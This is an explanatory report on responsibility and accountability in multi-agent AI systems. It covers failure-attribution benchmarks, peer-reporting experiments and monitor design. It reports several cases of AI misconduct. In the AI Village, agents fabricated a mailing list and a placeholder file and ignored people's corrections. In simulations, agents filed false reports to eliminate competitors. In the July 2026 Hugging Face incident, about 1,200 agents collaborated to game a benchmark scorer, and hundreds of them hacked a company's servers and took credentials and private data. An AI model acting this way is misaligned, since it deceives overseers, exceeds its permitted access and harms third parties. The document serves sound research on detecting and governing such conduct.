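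AI Digest, a non-profit project, runs a public experiment called the AI Village, in which agents from several companies share a group chat and a file system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe what happened in mid-2025 when four of these agents were organising an event:

1. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up.
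2. Sonnet did not reply that there was no such list. It created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".
3. Every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real.
4. The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox.
5. A person finally stopped the search, which had taken up more than eight hours of each agent's time.

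Several agents could have prevented this. If o3 had not invented the list, the team would have had nothing to search for. If Sonnet had reported that it could not find a list, the search would probably have ended then. If the other agents had believed the people who corrected them, the team would have saved most of the time it spent searching.

Each of these mistakes passes the but-for test, meaning that the harm would have been avoided without it. Benchmarks for failure attribution use a version of this test. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an error is decisive if correcting it would have rescued the run. Several errors can meet this condition, so the convention is to choose the earliest, which in the AI Village is o3's invention. Choosing the earliest error helps a developer find where the trouble began, but it does not show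 that o3 was more at fault than Sonnet.

### When a checker misses someone else's mistake

For their benchmark, TraceElephant, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, attributing a failure to the earliest step at which it becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the failure is not yet inevitable when the mistake occurs. In their example, one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier that should detect such errors misses it, so the verifier is responsible for the failure. The robots' contract is similar, since blame for the whole contract depends on who fails at the last reparation.

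A sample run from the benchmark shows how much this rule depends on the verifier's job description. In it, a team plans a three-day visit to Walt Disney World. A search agent looks up parks and ticket types, a planner drafts an itinerary with one park per day, a verifier confirms the plan is feasible, and the planner sends it to the user.

The real run went well, but suppose the search agent had wrongly reported that a standard ticket covers several parks a day, and the planner had put two parks on the first day. The verifier was told to check whether the plan was "feasible for a family". If that includes the ticket rules, the verifier is responsible for the bad plan. If it covers only things like walking distances, the search agent is responsible, or the planner if it should have checked its sources.

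The rule therefore presupposes that each agent has been assigned certain mistakes to catch. If the designer did not assign these backup duties, the people who label the runs have to infer them from the agents' roles. Chen and colleagues' formal definition does not mention duties. It places the failure at the first step from which every feasible continuation fails. Taken literally, this would often move the failure to the end of the run, because an agent with no duty to check anything might still notice the mistake. For example, the planner could have spotted the ticket problem while writing the final answer.

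In the AI Village, o3 is probably the responsible agent under the rule, since Reid and colleagues mention no agent whose job was to check such claims. But if an agent that looks up a file has a duty to report when the file is missing, Sonnet is responsible under the rule.

Experts also disagree about such cases. Three experienced developers first labelled the TraceElephant runs independently. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. They then settled their differences by discussion, so the final labels look more certain than the first judgements were.

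### A coder, a checker and a second checker

In a simpler case, a coder writes a bug, a checker misses it, and the bug reaches users. Either could have prevented this. Two numerical measures are available besides the rules above.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility in 2004. It equals 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent. The outcome already depends on the coder, because the bug would not exist if the coder had done its job. It also depends on the checker, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1 for both.

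The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is based on every possible order in which the agents could fail one after another. An agent's share is the fraction of these orders in which its failure is the one that lets the bug reach users. With two agents, the last to fail always lets the bug through, and each is last in half of the orders, so each gets half.

In one variant, a second checker also misses the bug. In another, three checkers vote on each change, two approvals are enough to release it, and all three approve the buggy change.

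| Rule | Coder and one checker | Coder and two checkers in a row | Coder and three checkers who vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | coder | coder | coder |
| TraceElephant's rule | checker | second checker | second checker to vote |
| But-for test | both | all three | coder only |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1 each | coder 1, each checker 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/3 each | coder 1/2, each checker 1/6 |

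Under the but-for test, none of the three checkers is responsible, because changing one vote still leaves a majority of two to one for release. Chockler and Halpern's measure takes into account that the checkers could have stopped the release together. One other vote would have to change before a given checker's vote mattered, so *k* is 1 and the degree of responsibility is 1/2. The Shapley value gives each checker 1/6 because its failure decides the outcome in 4 of the 24 possible orders, those where the coder and exactly one other checker have already failed.

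The sea patrol example, in which no agent reported the intruder, resembles the case with two checkers in a row. If the drone, the helicopter and the boat could each have sent the report, the but-for test identifies all three as responsible, whereas it was hard to identify any of them under the previous section's stricter definition of causal responsibility.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, use Shapley values in an automatic method to measure how much the team depends on each agent. They multiply this measure by how much the result would improve if the agent performed normally, and they count an agent only if the task would then succeed. The coder and the checker would probably get the same score, so a developer who wanted to name one agent would still need another rule.

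### Whether redundancy should dilute responsibility

Adding a second checker reduces the first checker's Shapley share from a half to a third, although the first checker has done the same thing in both cases. One argument for the smaller share is that the first checker's mistake is less dangerous when there is a second checker. If each independently misses 10 percent of bugs, a bug that gets past the first has a 10 percent chance of reaching users, instead of being certain to. But a designer usually adds a second checker to make the system safer, not to allow the first to check less carefully.

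Diluted penalties can even make the system less safe. Suppose a bug that reaches users costs the agents 60 points in total, split by Shapley value, and a proper check costs an agent 25 points of effort. The coder has written a bug:

- **One checker:** it loses 30 points if it skips the check and 25 if it does the work, so it does better to check.
- **Two checkers:** each loses 20 points if both skip the check and nothing if only the other one does the work. Either way, skipping beats paying 25, so neither checks.

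Giving the full 60-point penalty to every agent that passes the but-for test would help, because a checker that expected the other to skip its check would then do its own. But each might still rely on the other. A penalty of more than 25 points for skipping a check, whether or not a bug gets through, avoids this problem if a monitor can detect skipped checks. Both approaches assume that penalties influence the agents, for example through training.

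Shapley shares add up to one, so they are convenient for dividing a fixed cost, such as compensation to users. For judging conduct, it is probably better to count each missed check in full, no matter how many other agents also missed the bug.

Two checkers may also provide less protection than expected because they can make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. If a designer uses one model for both checkers and both miss the same bug, the designer is partly responsible.

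### How well automatic methods find the agent and the step

Reading long records by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. The first widely used benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs. Early methods found the decisive step in fewer than 20 percent of them, and Ma and colleagues raised this to as much as 36.2 percent.

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the year's strongest results. It trains a small neural network on 3,208 failed runs. The network evaluates each step using the steps before and after it and the same agent's other actions. The runs come from TracerTraj, a dataset that *AgenTracer* created by replaying runs with changes and inserting faults.

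| Benchmark | Failed runs tested | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracerTraj | 790 | ASCon | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| Who&When | 184 | ASCon with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| TraceElephant | 220 | GPT-4o agent that reads the records and re-runs suspect steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The small network did much worse on unfamiliar runs. On Who&When, which was not part of its training, it found the right agent in 45.7 percent of cases and the right step in 20.1 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone scored 58.7 and 22.3 percent. Together they reached the figures in the table, so the network evidently adds information that the larger model does not extract on its own.

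Finding the responsible agent is easier than finding the decisive step, partly because there are fewer agents than steps. In two of the three systems in TraceElephant, runs average about 20 and 29 calls to the language model, so a random guess at the step would be right about 3 to 5 percent of the time. Early mistakes are especially hard to find in Magentic-One, a system with a central orchestrator. Accuracy was 8 percent for decisive steps in the first third of a run and 52 percent for those in the last third, probably because a bad plan may do no visible harm until much later.

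The method that re-runs suspect steps is a limited form of the but-for test. It picks up to three candidate steps, steers the agent away from the supposed mistake in each, and checks the next three steps. It doesn't run the task to the end because Chen and colleagues found that many runs would fail anyway due to weaknesses in the system's design. Re-running raised step accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 percent.

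These scores also depend on which rule produced the labels. If a coder errs and a checker misses the bug, "the coder" is the right answer under the earliest-error convention but the wrong one in TraceElephant. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark with 12,326 failed runs, avoids some of the guesswork. It replays the start of a successful run and then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the runs that then fail, so the inserted error passes the but-for test. But the label still identifies that error even if a later agent had a duty to catch it.

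*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have several plausible attributions, and that language models seemed bad at attribution largely because of how earlier benchmarks were designed.

Sometimes the task is at fault rather than the agent, for instance when a test rejects a correct solution. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Codex, when it could run the code, nearly matched human judgement of which was at fault in a software benchmark, with agreement of 0.833 with people, compared with 0.929 among people. Weaker models tended to attribute failures to the task and made up plausible defences of the agent, which is worrying if one model has to judge another.

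None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

### What the records can prove

Even a very capable investigator needs adequate records. The Who&When benchmark records what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that, without these inputs, developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the benchmark's failures. When they hid the inputs and the system description in their own benchmark, accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66 to 54 percent, and accuracy in identifying the responsible step fell from 30 to 17 percent.

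Whether an agent is responsible can depend on the inputs it received. Suppose the software team's log records only that the deployer released an untested change. Without the checker's message to the deployer, we can't tell whether the deployer ignored a warning that the checker had skipped the test or had no way to know.

Han sets a stricter standard, with three possible verdicts. The records support a violation if every run that could have produced them breaks the rule, and exclude one if no such run does. Otherwise the verdict is "unknown", and a missing record never counts as evidence that something did not happen. Han applied this standard to 156 TraceElephant runs and four types of rule, such as which evidence a team may use. The records did not establish a violation in any run. They left the verdict unknown in 147 runs and excluded only one narrow type of failure in the other nine.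 Records good enough to suggest a likely culprit may therefore fall well short of proof.

Language models sometimes give a definite verdict when the evidence doesn't support one. Han removed the decisive records from a set of cases and asked a model for its verdict. With a generic prompt, it gave a definite answer in 576 of 768 cases where the right answer was "unknown". When the prompt stated what evidence each verdict required, it did so in 53 of the 533 cases where it completed an answer. A designer who lets a model assign blame should therefore state the standard of proof and allow "unknown" as an answer.

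Failure attribution also starts from bad outcomes, so it misses violations that happen to do no harm, like many in Han's experiments with a broken evidence rule. If the software checker skips every test and 95 percent of the coder's changes have no bugs, an analysis of failures would cover only one violation in 20.

### Harm with no decisive step

A bad outcome can also occur without any violation. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) imagine robots and drones that help after an earthquake. One robot has to deliver supplies, but it is blocking a narrow route that another robot needs for a rescue. It gives way and takes a detour, which should delay it by an hour. It then meets an obstacle that is not on the map and takes several more hours to clear, and the wounded people waiting for the supplies get much worse.

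Every robot did what it should have done. The delivery robot could have asked for a new mapping flight, but its norms allowed this only if the map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old.

Reid and colleagues use the term diffuse causation for harm that emerges from many actions that were each reasonable. They conclude that such harm can only be attributed to the participating agents together. They therefore recommend that organisations decide in advance which role, system owner or approver is accountable, so that accountability does not depend on finding one decisive agent afterwards.

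In other cases agents do make mistakes, but an investigator can find them only by comparing what several agents did. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) looks first for what went wrong, then for who did it. A language model considers one possible error at a time, such as "an agent deviated from the task requirements", and decides whether the whole record supports it, contradicts it or leaves it open. For each supported error, the model then names the agent or agents responsible.

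### The agent that acted and the person who authorised it

Even if the records show which agent caused the harm, someone harmed by untested software will still want to know which person or organisation that agent was acting for. Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the agent that caused an outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies who authorised the agent's action.

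The agent that caused a failure may not have authorised the action that led to it. If an engineer tells the checker to skip a test because of a deadline, the checker causes the resulting failure, but the engineer authorised skipping the test. Or suppose the coder has no permission to release software, so it asks the deployer, which does. The deployer assumes the request is legitimate and releases the software. The log records a release by the deployer, but nobody with the authority to approve it did so. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent check for current authorisation before every sensitive action and not treat another agent's request as proof of it.

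Principal attribution fails if several people's agents share one account, if an agent serves several people without recording whose task it is doing, or if the organisation never linked the agent to an owner. These problems are easier to fix than diffuse causation. Each running copy of an agent needs its own identity, linked to a named owner, and Reid and colleagues say that mature standards for this already exist. Assigning these identities is simplest when one organisation controls all the agents.

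### Account, judgement and remedy

Cranefield and Oren divide accountability into three phases: the agent gives an account to whoever asked for it, the two sides debate it, and the side that asked reaches a judgement, which may include a remedy.

After the delayed delivery, the human operator asks the delivery robot which route it took and why it did not take a more direct one. The robot replies that the rescue robot was in the way, and the rescue robot confirms that it was on an urgent mission. The operator then asks why the delivery robot did not request a mapping flight, and the robot cites the norm about the age of the map. The operator finds no fault with either robot but still orders several remedies. A large drone takes supplies to the wounded. Robots may now request a flight when their map is an hour old. The mapping drones will fly more often for a week, which means postponing their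 maintenance.

Accountability adds to attribution mainly by revealing problems that are no agent's fault. Here the questions revealed a badly chosen norm, whereas a search for a guilty agent would have found nobody. Cranefield and Oren list four types of remedy: correcting the failure, sanctions, compensation, and steps to prevent a repetition. Only sanctions clearly require someone to be at fault. For the software team, the most useful remedy might be to rewrite rule 3, whichever agent is blamed.

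Remedies can cause new failures. A few days later in the story, several mapping drones stop working because they missed maintenance. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator did not consult a technician, so the operator, who had held the robots to account, must now answer for a decision too. Cranefield and Oren also warn that each inquiry tends to add rules for everyone. When a drone from a warm country crashes because its battery check did not account for the cold, the supervisor makes every drone adopt a new check, although perhaps only the drones from warm countries needed it.

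Researchers disagree about whether an AI agent can be accountable. Cranefield and Oren want agents to give accounts and demand them, while Reid and colleagues write that an AI "is not sanctionable and cannot be held answerable for its actions". The disagreement is smaller than it looks if one separates the phases of accountability. A software agent can supply information, answer questions and follow a new norm, but compensation and penalties have to fall on people or organisations, which is why principal attribution matters.

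The account may be the weakest part when the agent is a language model. The fictional robots in the story describe their reasons accurately, but a language model's stated reasoning does not always match what determined its action, as Reid and colleagues point out. A model can also invent a norm, just as Sonnet invented the mailing list. Whoever judges the account therefore needs independent records to compare it with. Reid and colleagues suggest that the system in the AI Village could have tagged each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. Anyone who opened the mailing list would then have seen that Sonnet had created it without a source.

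## Language-model agents that report each other's violations

A designer can give every agent a duty to report violations while the system is running, instead of relying only on an investigator who reads the records of a failed run after the harm is done. Compliant agents then act as monitors, but violators can file reports too. Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt tested the effects of such reporting in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, using language models that compete in three simulated settings.

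### Three competitions and a duty to report

| | Social media marketing | Chatbot services | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task in each round | write a post that advertises a product | answer the same user request as one opponent | catch up to 100 fish from a shared lake |
| Reward | votes from 64 simulated users | 1 point for winning the votes of five simulated users | number of fish caught |
| Source of the norms | Meta's advertising policies | OpenAI's usage policies and terms | a United Nations code for responsible fishing |
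| What an agent sees of the others | the most popular posts | its last opponent's answer | every agent's catch |
| Number of agents | 16, 32 or 64 | 16, 32 or 64 | 4 to 20 |

Each run lasted up to 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated each setting with eight random seeds. The agents ran on versions of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model. Half of the agents were meant to comply with the norms and half were not.

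The researchers made some of the violators by training them on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, because earlier research had found that such narrow training also makes a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. The compliant agents in those runs had the same amount of training on good advice and secure code. The other violators had no extra training but received one of three prompts. The mildest told them to win at all costs, the second hinted that the enforcement system could eliminate competitors, and the third told them outright to file reports for that purpose.

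The researchers gave all agents the norms and told them that reporting violations was "every agent's responsibility". This was a weak duty, since the same instructions marked reports as optional and nothing happened to agents that didn't report. In early runs of the chatbot setting, compliant agents often missed obvious violations, so the researchers added a reminder to consider whether the last opponent had broken a norm. In the same sentence, they told agents to think about their place on the leaderboard, which may have suggested a link between reporting and winning.

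### False reports

In the first experiments, any report removed its target, which earned nothing for the rest of the run. The specially trained violators broke norms much more often than compliant agents did, for example by inventing product claims and faking endorsements. In the marketing and chatbot settings, they also filed many false reports against agents that had broken no norm. One agent reported the seller of a competing product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". As a result, compliant agents disappeared nearly as fast as violators.

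The violators' training data contained nothing about reports. Ye and Steinhardt got the same pattern with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. They also found that, in the marketing setting, agents trained on 20,000 bad examples filed more false reports than agents trained on 10,000, while more good examples led to more accurate reports. The chatbot reminder can't explain the false reports in marketing, because agents there did not receive it.

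In the fishing setting, the trained violators' reports were mostly accurate. The researchers' explanation is that an agent in the marketing setting gains as much from removing one competitor as another, whereas a fisher who takes too much harms everyone who uses the lake. This fits the lake's settings. It holds at most 3,000 fish, and the population grows fastest when the lake is half full, by 225 fish a round. That is about 11 fish for each of the 20 agents, and a single agent that takes 100 uses up nearly half of the growth.

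But removing a moderate fisher also left about 11 more fish a round for the others, and an agent lost nothing by reporting, so a purely selfish agent had a reason to report everyone. The agents prompted to win at all costs nearly did report everyone, and within three rounds their reports had removed most of the agents, compliant or not. The trained violators' accurate reports therefore depended on their interests happening to match the norm, and a designer should not rely on such a match.

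### Five ways to act on a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms:

1. **Naive:** every report removes its target.
2. **Checked:** a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, looks at the target's last three rounds and the reason for the report. The target goes only if the model finds a clear violation. An agent whose report fails can try again in the next round at no cost.
3. **Backfire:** the same check applies, but if the report fails, the reporter goes instead.
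4. **RepVote:** each agent has a reputation for accurate reports. When it reports another agent, its reputation is added to that agent's suspicion score. The small model checks the target only when the score reaches 2/3.
5. **EscRepVote:** this works like RepVote, but false reports carry a heavier penalty in the reputation formula, and each one adds a larger penalty than the one before.

The reputation formula is:

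reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *p*)

Here *v* is the number of reports that the small model confirmed, and *p* is a penalty that depends on *f*, the number it rejected. A new agent has a reputation of 2/3, just enough to trigger a check by itself. Suppose an agent files two valid reports and then two false ones:

| Rule | Penalty *p* | After two valid reports | After one false report | After two false reports |
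|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepVote | *f* | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Penalty factor of 3, no escalation | 3*f* | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/11 = 0.36 |
| EscRepVote | 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*) | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 4/14 = 0.29 |

The middle rule shows what escalation adds, though it was not one of the five mechanisms. Under EscRepVote, the agent can no longer trigger a check alone after its first false report. After the second, triggering one would take three agents with its reputation. To get back to 2/3, the agent would need 16 more valid reports, compared with two under RepVote.

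Escalation is meant to stop an agent from hiding false reports among accurate ones. An agent that files 300 reports can keep its reputation at 2/3 or above throughout while including up to 100 false reports under RepVote, 42 under the middle rule and 9 under EscRepVote.

The drawback is that an honest agent receives the same penalty when it or the small model makes a mistake. If the agent later witnesses a serious violation, its report may have no effect unless another agent also reports the violation.

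### No mechanism wins everywhere

The researchers tested each mechanism in 12 settings, one for each pairing of the three competitions with the four kinds of violator. They scored each mechanism on how well it removes violators while sparing compliant agents. Higher scores are better, and random removal scores 1.

| Mechanism | Settings where it came first | Settings where it came first or second | Lowest score | Highest score |
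|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 2 | 3 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 5 | 6 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 4 | 11 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote is the most consistent mechanism, and in the one setting where it came third, it missed second place by 0.01. Backfire came first more often, but in all five of those settings the prompt hinted at false reports or demanded them, and violators that file many false reports soon remove themselves under Backfire. With the specially trained violators in the chatbot setting, Backfire scored worst of all the mechanisms, below random removal, because it also removes honest agents whose reports fail.

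EscRepVote reduces the influence of an agent that files false reports, but removes it only if another agent's report against it succeeds. This is slower, but it is safer for honest reporters, so it is probably the better choice when a designer does not know what kind of violators to expect.

Small differences between the scores mean little. In a second test with four seeds instead of eight, EscRepVote scored 3.40 with trained violators in the marketing setting, compared with 2.76 in the main experiment. The choice of 3 as the penalty factor is also based on this smaller test, where 3 did best in six of nine settings.

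### Limits of the experiments

A language model, GPT-5 mini, judged which agents had broken a norm. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, judged the same agents and agreed with it on 81 to 89 percent of them. Most disagreements were about violators that GPT-5 mini had missed. Of the agents GPT-5 mini cleared, GPT-5.4 judged 13 percent to be violators in marketing, 28 percent in the chatbot setting and 37 percent in fishing. Some of the "false" reports were therefore probably accurate, especially in fishing. These errors probably don't account for the main finding, because agents that filed false reports sometimes wrote down their motive.

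Each agent was also either good or bad throughout. A real agent might comply for months and then break a norm under pressure, or report honestly except when the violator is a partner. All the agents were competitors, unlike those in the July 2026 incident described in the next section. The experiments also leave out attacks aimed directly at the small checking model, which would be an obvious target for a capable attacker. The most explicit prompt did tell violators to invent clever justifications for their reports, which the checking model reads.

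The experiments are more informative about false reports than about missing ones. If compliant agents do not look for violations, or see them and do not report them, none of the five mechanisms has anything to act on. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a platform could make each agent review a randomly chosen agent every few rounds, or pay a small bonus for accurate reports. They warn that each could be abused in its own way.

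### Other protections against false reports, and for honest reporters

*Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes a different test for reports of secret collusion between robots. The system's manager accepts a report only if the accused robots' later behaviour fits the pattern the report describes. An honest robot will rarely behave that way, so a false report has a negative expected payoff. The method suits violations that continue for some time. It would not help the software team much, because by the time a deployer has released a second untested change, the first is already on users' machines.

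Honest reporters may need protection from the agents they report. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) design a procedure for AI agents that disclose wrongdoing by the company that made them. A report normally goes to the company's compliance office first, but urgent reports go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator. A pseudonym replaces the reporter's name, and only designated investigators can look up that name. They don't extend the procedure to reports about other agents, which they call "perhaps the most difficult case to argue", because it is unclear how much one agent knows about another.

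Agents can have reputations under pseudonyms, as long as each agent keeps the same one. In the simulations, agents learned who had been removed but not who had reported them. Hiding the reporter's identity offers little protection in a small team. If only the deployer could have known that a test was missing, the checker can guess who reported it once anyone acts on the report. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models unverifiable reports of this kind as a game between a principal, an agent and a monitor.

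### What should follow a confirmed violation

In the simulations, every confirmed violation had the same consequence, whatever the reason for it. Slavkovik and colleagues, in their paper on disobedience, separate three steps that this combines. The institution first establishes whether an agent broke a norm, then judges what kind of violation it was, and only then chooses a response. They distinguish unintentional violations from four kinds of disobedience:

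| Kind of violation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | an agent did not know that the norm existed | a milder response, and clearer information about the norms |
| Direct disobedience | a driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | a sanction, and a review of the monitoring |
| Justified exception | the taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | a record of the violation, but no sanction |
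| Civil disobedience | activists openly post health images that a platform bans, and accept the penalty | a sanction, and a review of the norm |
| Trolling | a car always speeds, to show that its owner can afford the fines | a sanction, and perhaps a review of the sanctions, but not of the norm |

The institution asks the agent for its reasons and compares them with the evidence. If it can't confirm an excuse or a justification, it treats the case as direct disobedience. This default matters with language models, which can easily produce a plausible excuse. It also means that the institution sanctions an agent that has a good reason but poor records.

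Keeping the first step separate from the third means the record still shows that the taxi with the sick passenger broke the speed limit, even after the institution waives the fine. Recording the trip as compliant would be the mistake that Governatori's privacy example illustrates, where a repaired violation is treated as a lawful act.

The scheme also clarifies a flaw in Backfire, which removes the reporter whether a false report was an honest mistake or an attempt to eliminate a competitor. The reputation mechanisms don't consider the reason for a false report either, but they respond mildly to the first one and more severely to a pattern. They use frequency as a rough substitute for intent, which is probably sensible when nobody can trust the agents' explanations.

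The table's response to justified exceptions seems too narrow. It doesn't include a review of the norm, since the norm is supposed to be sound and the situation unusual. But the original rule 3 requires a deployer to release every change it receives from the checker. If the deployer holds back untested changes week after week, each case is a justified exception, and together they are good evidence that the rule should be rewritten.

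### Who checks the monitor

Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the institution is infallible, and they leave appeals against its decisions to future work. In the simulations, the institution is a very small language model, and nobody checks its verdicts during a run.

A second monitor could check the first, but it would need checking too. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre describe this regress formally in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*. An enforcer's duty to punish violators is a new norm, which the enforcer can itself violate. Adding a second enforcer to punish the first creates a third norm, and so on. The series ends only if the norms at some level need no enforcer, either because they cannot be violated or because the consequences of violating them follow automatically.

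Ye and Steinhardt's system ends the series this way, since a program removes the target as soon as the small model confirms a report. Every verdict therefore takes effect, including wrong ones.

Another idea, from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, is to close the chain into a circle, so that B monitors A, C monitors how B does so, and A monitors C. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, objects that the members of such a circle can easily collude, because each has indirect control over its own monitor. He then shows that an endless chain has a similar problem if the monitors care only about their own payoffs.

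In his model, the first monitor investigates a possible crime, the second investigates whether the first made an unfounded accusation, and so on. A monitor that finds evidence can accept a bribe to hide it. Suppose the accused faces a fine of 100:

1. The first monitor needs a reward of at least 100 for exposing the crime, or the accused can offer it more to keep quiet.
2. A reward of 100 tempts the monitor to accuse people without investigating. If the second monitor detects an unfounded accusation 80 percent of the time, the fine for making one must be at least 125 to remove the temptation.
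3. The second monitor then needs a reward of at least 125, which requires a fine of at least 156 for its own unfounded accusations, and so on.

By the eleventh monitor, the reward is over 900. Strulovici proves that in a system designed to leave no room for bribes, no monitor in the chain investigates honestly if rewards have any upper limit and investigations sometimes miss the truth. He concludes that institutions need some people who behave ethically without being paid to.

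The theorem does not cover monitors that are honest for other reasons. The compliant agents in the simulations filed few false reports, although they would have gained from removing competitors. But 20,000 examples of unrelated bad advice and insecure code were enough to produce agents that did file false reports, so a designer can't assume that monitors will be honest.

A monitor can also be tested without a second monitor. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, imagines Ann, a restaurant owner who employs Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. She can't tell whether he has counted the money, so on some nights she secretly takes some out, and she pays him only if his report matches what she did.

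The payments have to reflect how often she takes money. Suppose she does so on one night in ten. With a flat payment, Bob could skip the count, always report that the till is correct and still collect his pay on nine nights out of ten. Under Rahman's formula, she pays him 10 for reporting a shortage on a night when she took money, and about 1.11 for reporting a correct till on any other night. If Bob always gives the same answer, he averages 1 a night, whichever answer he chooses. If he counts, he averages 2, so he does better to count as long as the effort costs him less than 1.

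Airport security uses the same method when it projects images of bombs onto baggage inspectors' screens. The designer of the software team could put changes with known bugs into the checker's queue. Even if the checker doesn't respond to rewards, this would show how many bugs it misses.

Rahman points out that the method is vulnerable to collusion because a worker who knows about a test can warn the monitor. The designer should therefore plant the bugs after the coder has submitted a change, without telling the coder. The deployer also needs to block these changes automatically, because otherwise a checker that fails the test would release a planted bug to users.

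## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident: agents that saw others break the rules

In Ye and Steinhardt's experiments, the agents competed with each other and had a duty to report violations. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to share a message board and cooperated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators found no agent that tried to tell a person.

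Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's own account is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gives more detail.

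### How the attack came about

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Many tasks were probably impossible to solve in the intended way. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198.

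On 8 July, an agent stuck on such a task left a request for help in a shared software service, where other agents found it. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts (the records of their reasoning and actions) and reject answers obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

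Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and private data. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the investigators had to work with

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They concentrated on events from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using improvised message boards since May and later broke into OpenAI's own systems, up to 19 July. The researchers could not run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it let them quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word.

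The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, far too much text to read by hand, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, do most of the searching. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and should include access to the models and their training data.

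The transcripts cover a bit over 90 percent of the activity on the board, so the evidence is fairly good on what most of the agents did but weaker on rare behaviour, including refusals.

### The agents that did not join

About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not take part in the attack, but that is not a count of refusals, because some may have finished before the attack began. The 533 agents active on the board during the attack give a better estimate. Over 90 percent of them joined, so at most 53 stayed out, and some of those may have been busy with other projects.

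Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, none of which looked for refusals. An unsigned website, *The Hugging Face Incident*, counts at least 20 transcripts in which an agent asked itself whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating or hacking. These agents did not necessarily decline, and many agents that recognised the attack as out of bounds joined it anyway.

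| What the agent did | Count | Documented examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned whether to take part | at least 20 transcripts, by the unofficial count | several |
| Declined | none published | up to four agents |
| Limited its own part in the attack | none published | one agent |
| Objected to a particular tactic | none published | one veto |
| Called on other agents to contain a problem | none published | one message |
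| Considered telling a person | 3 to 6 transcripts | three short passages |
| Tried to tell a person | 0 found | none |

One of the agents that declined had noticed that another agent probably controlled a Hugging Face account and had uploaded malicious datasets, perhaps to reach hidden records. The investigators paraphrase its conclusion as "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." They do not name this agent or say what it did next, so there is no evidence that it warned anyone.

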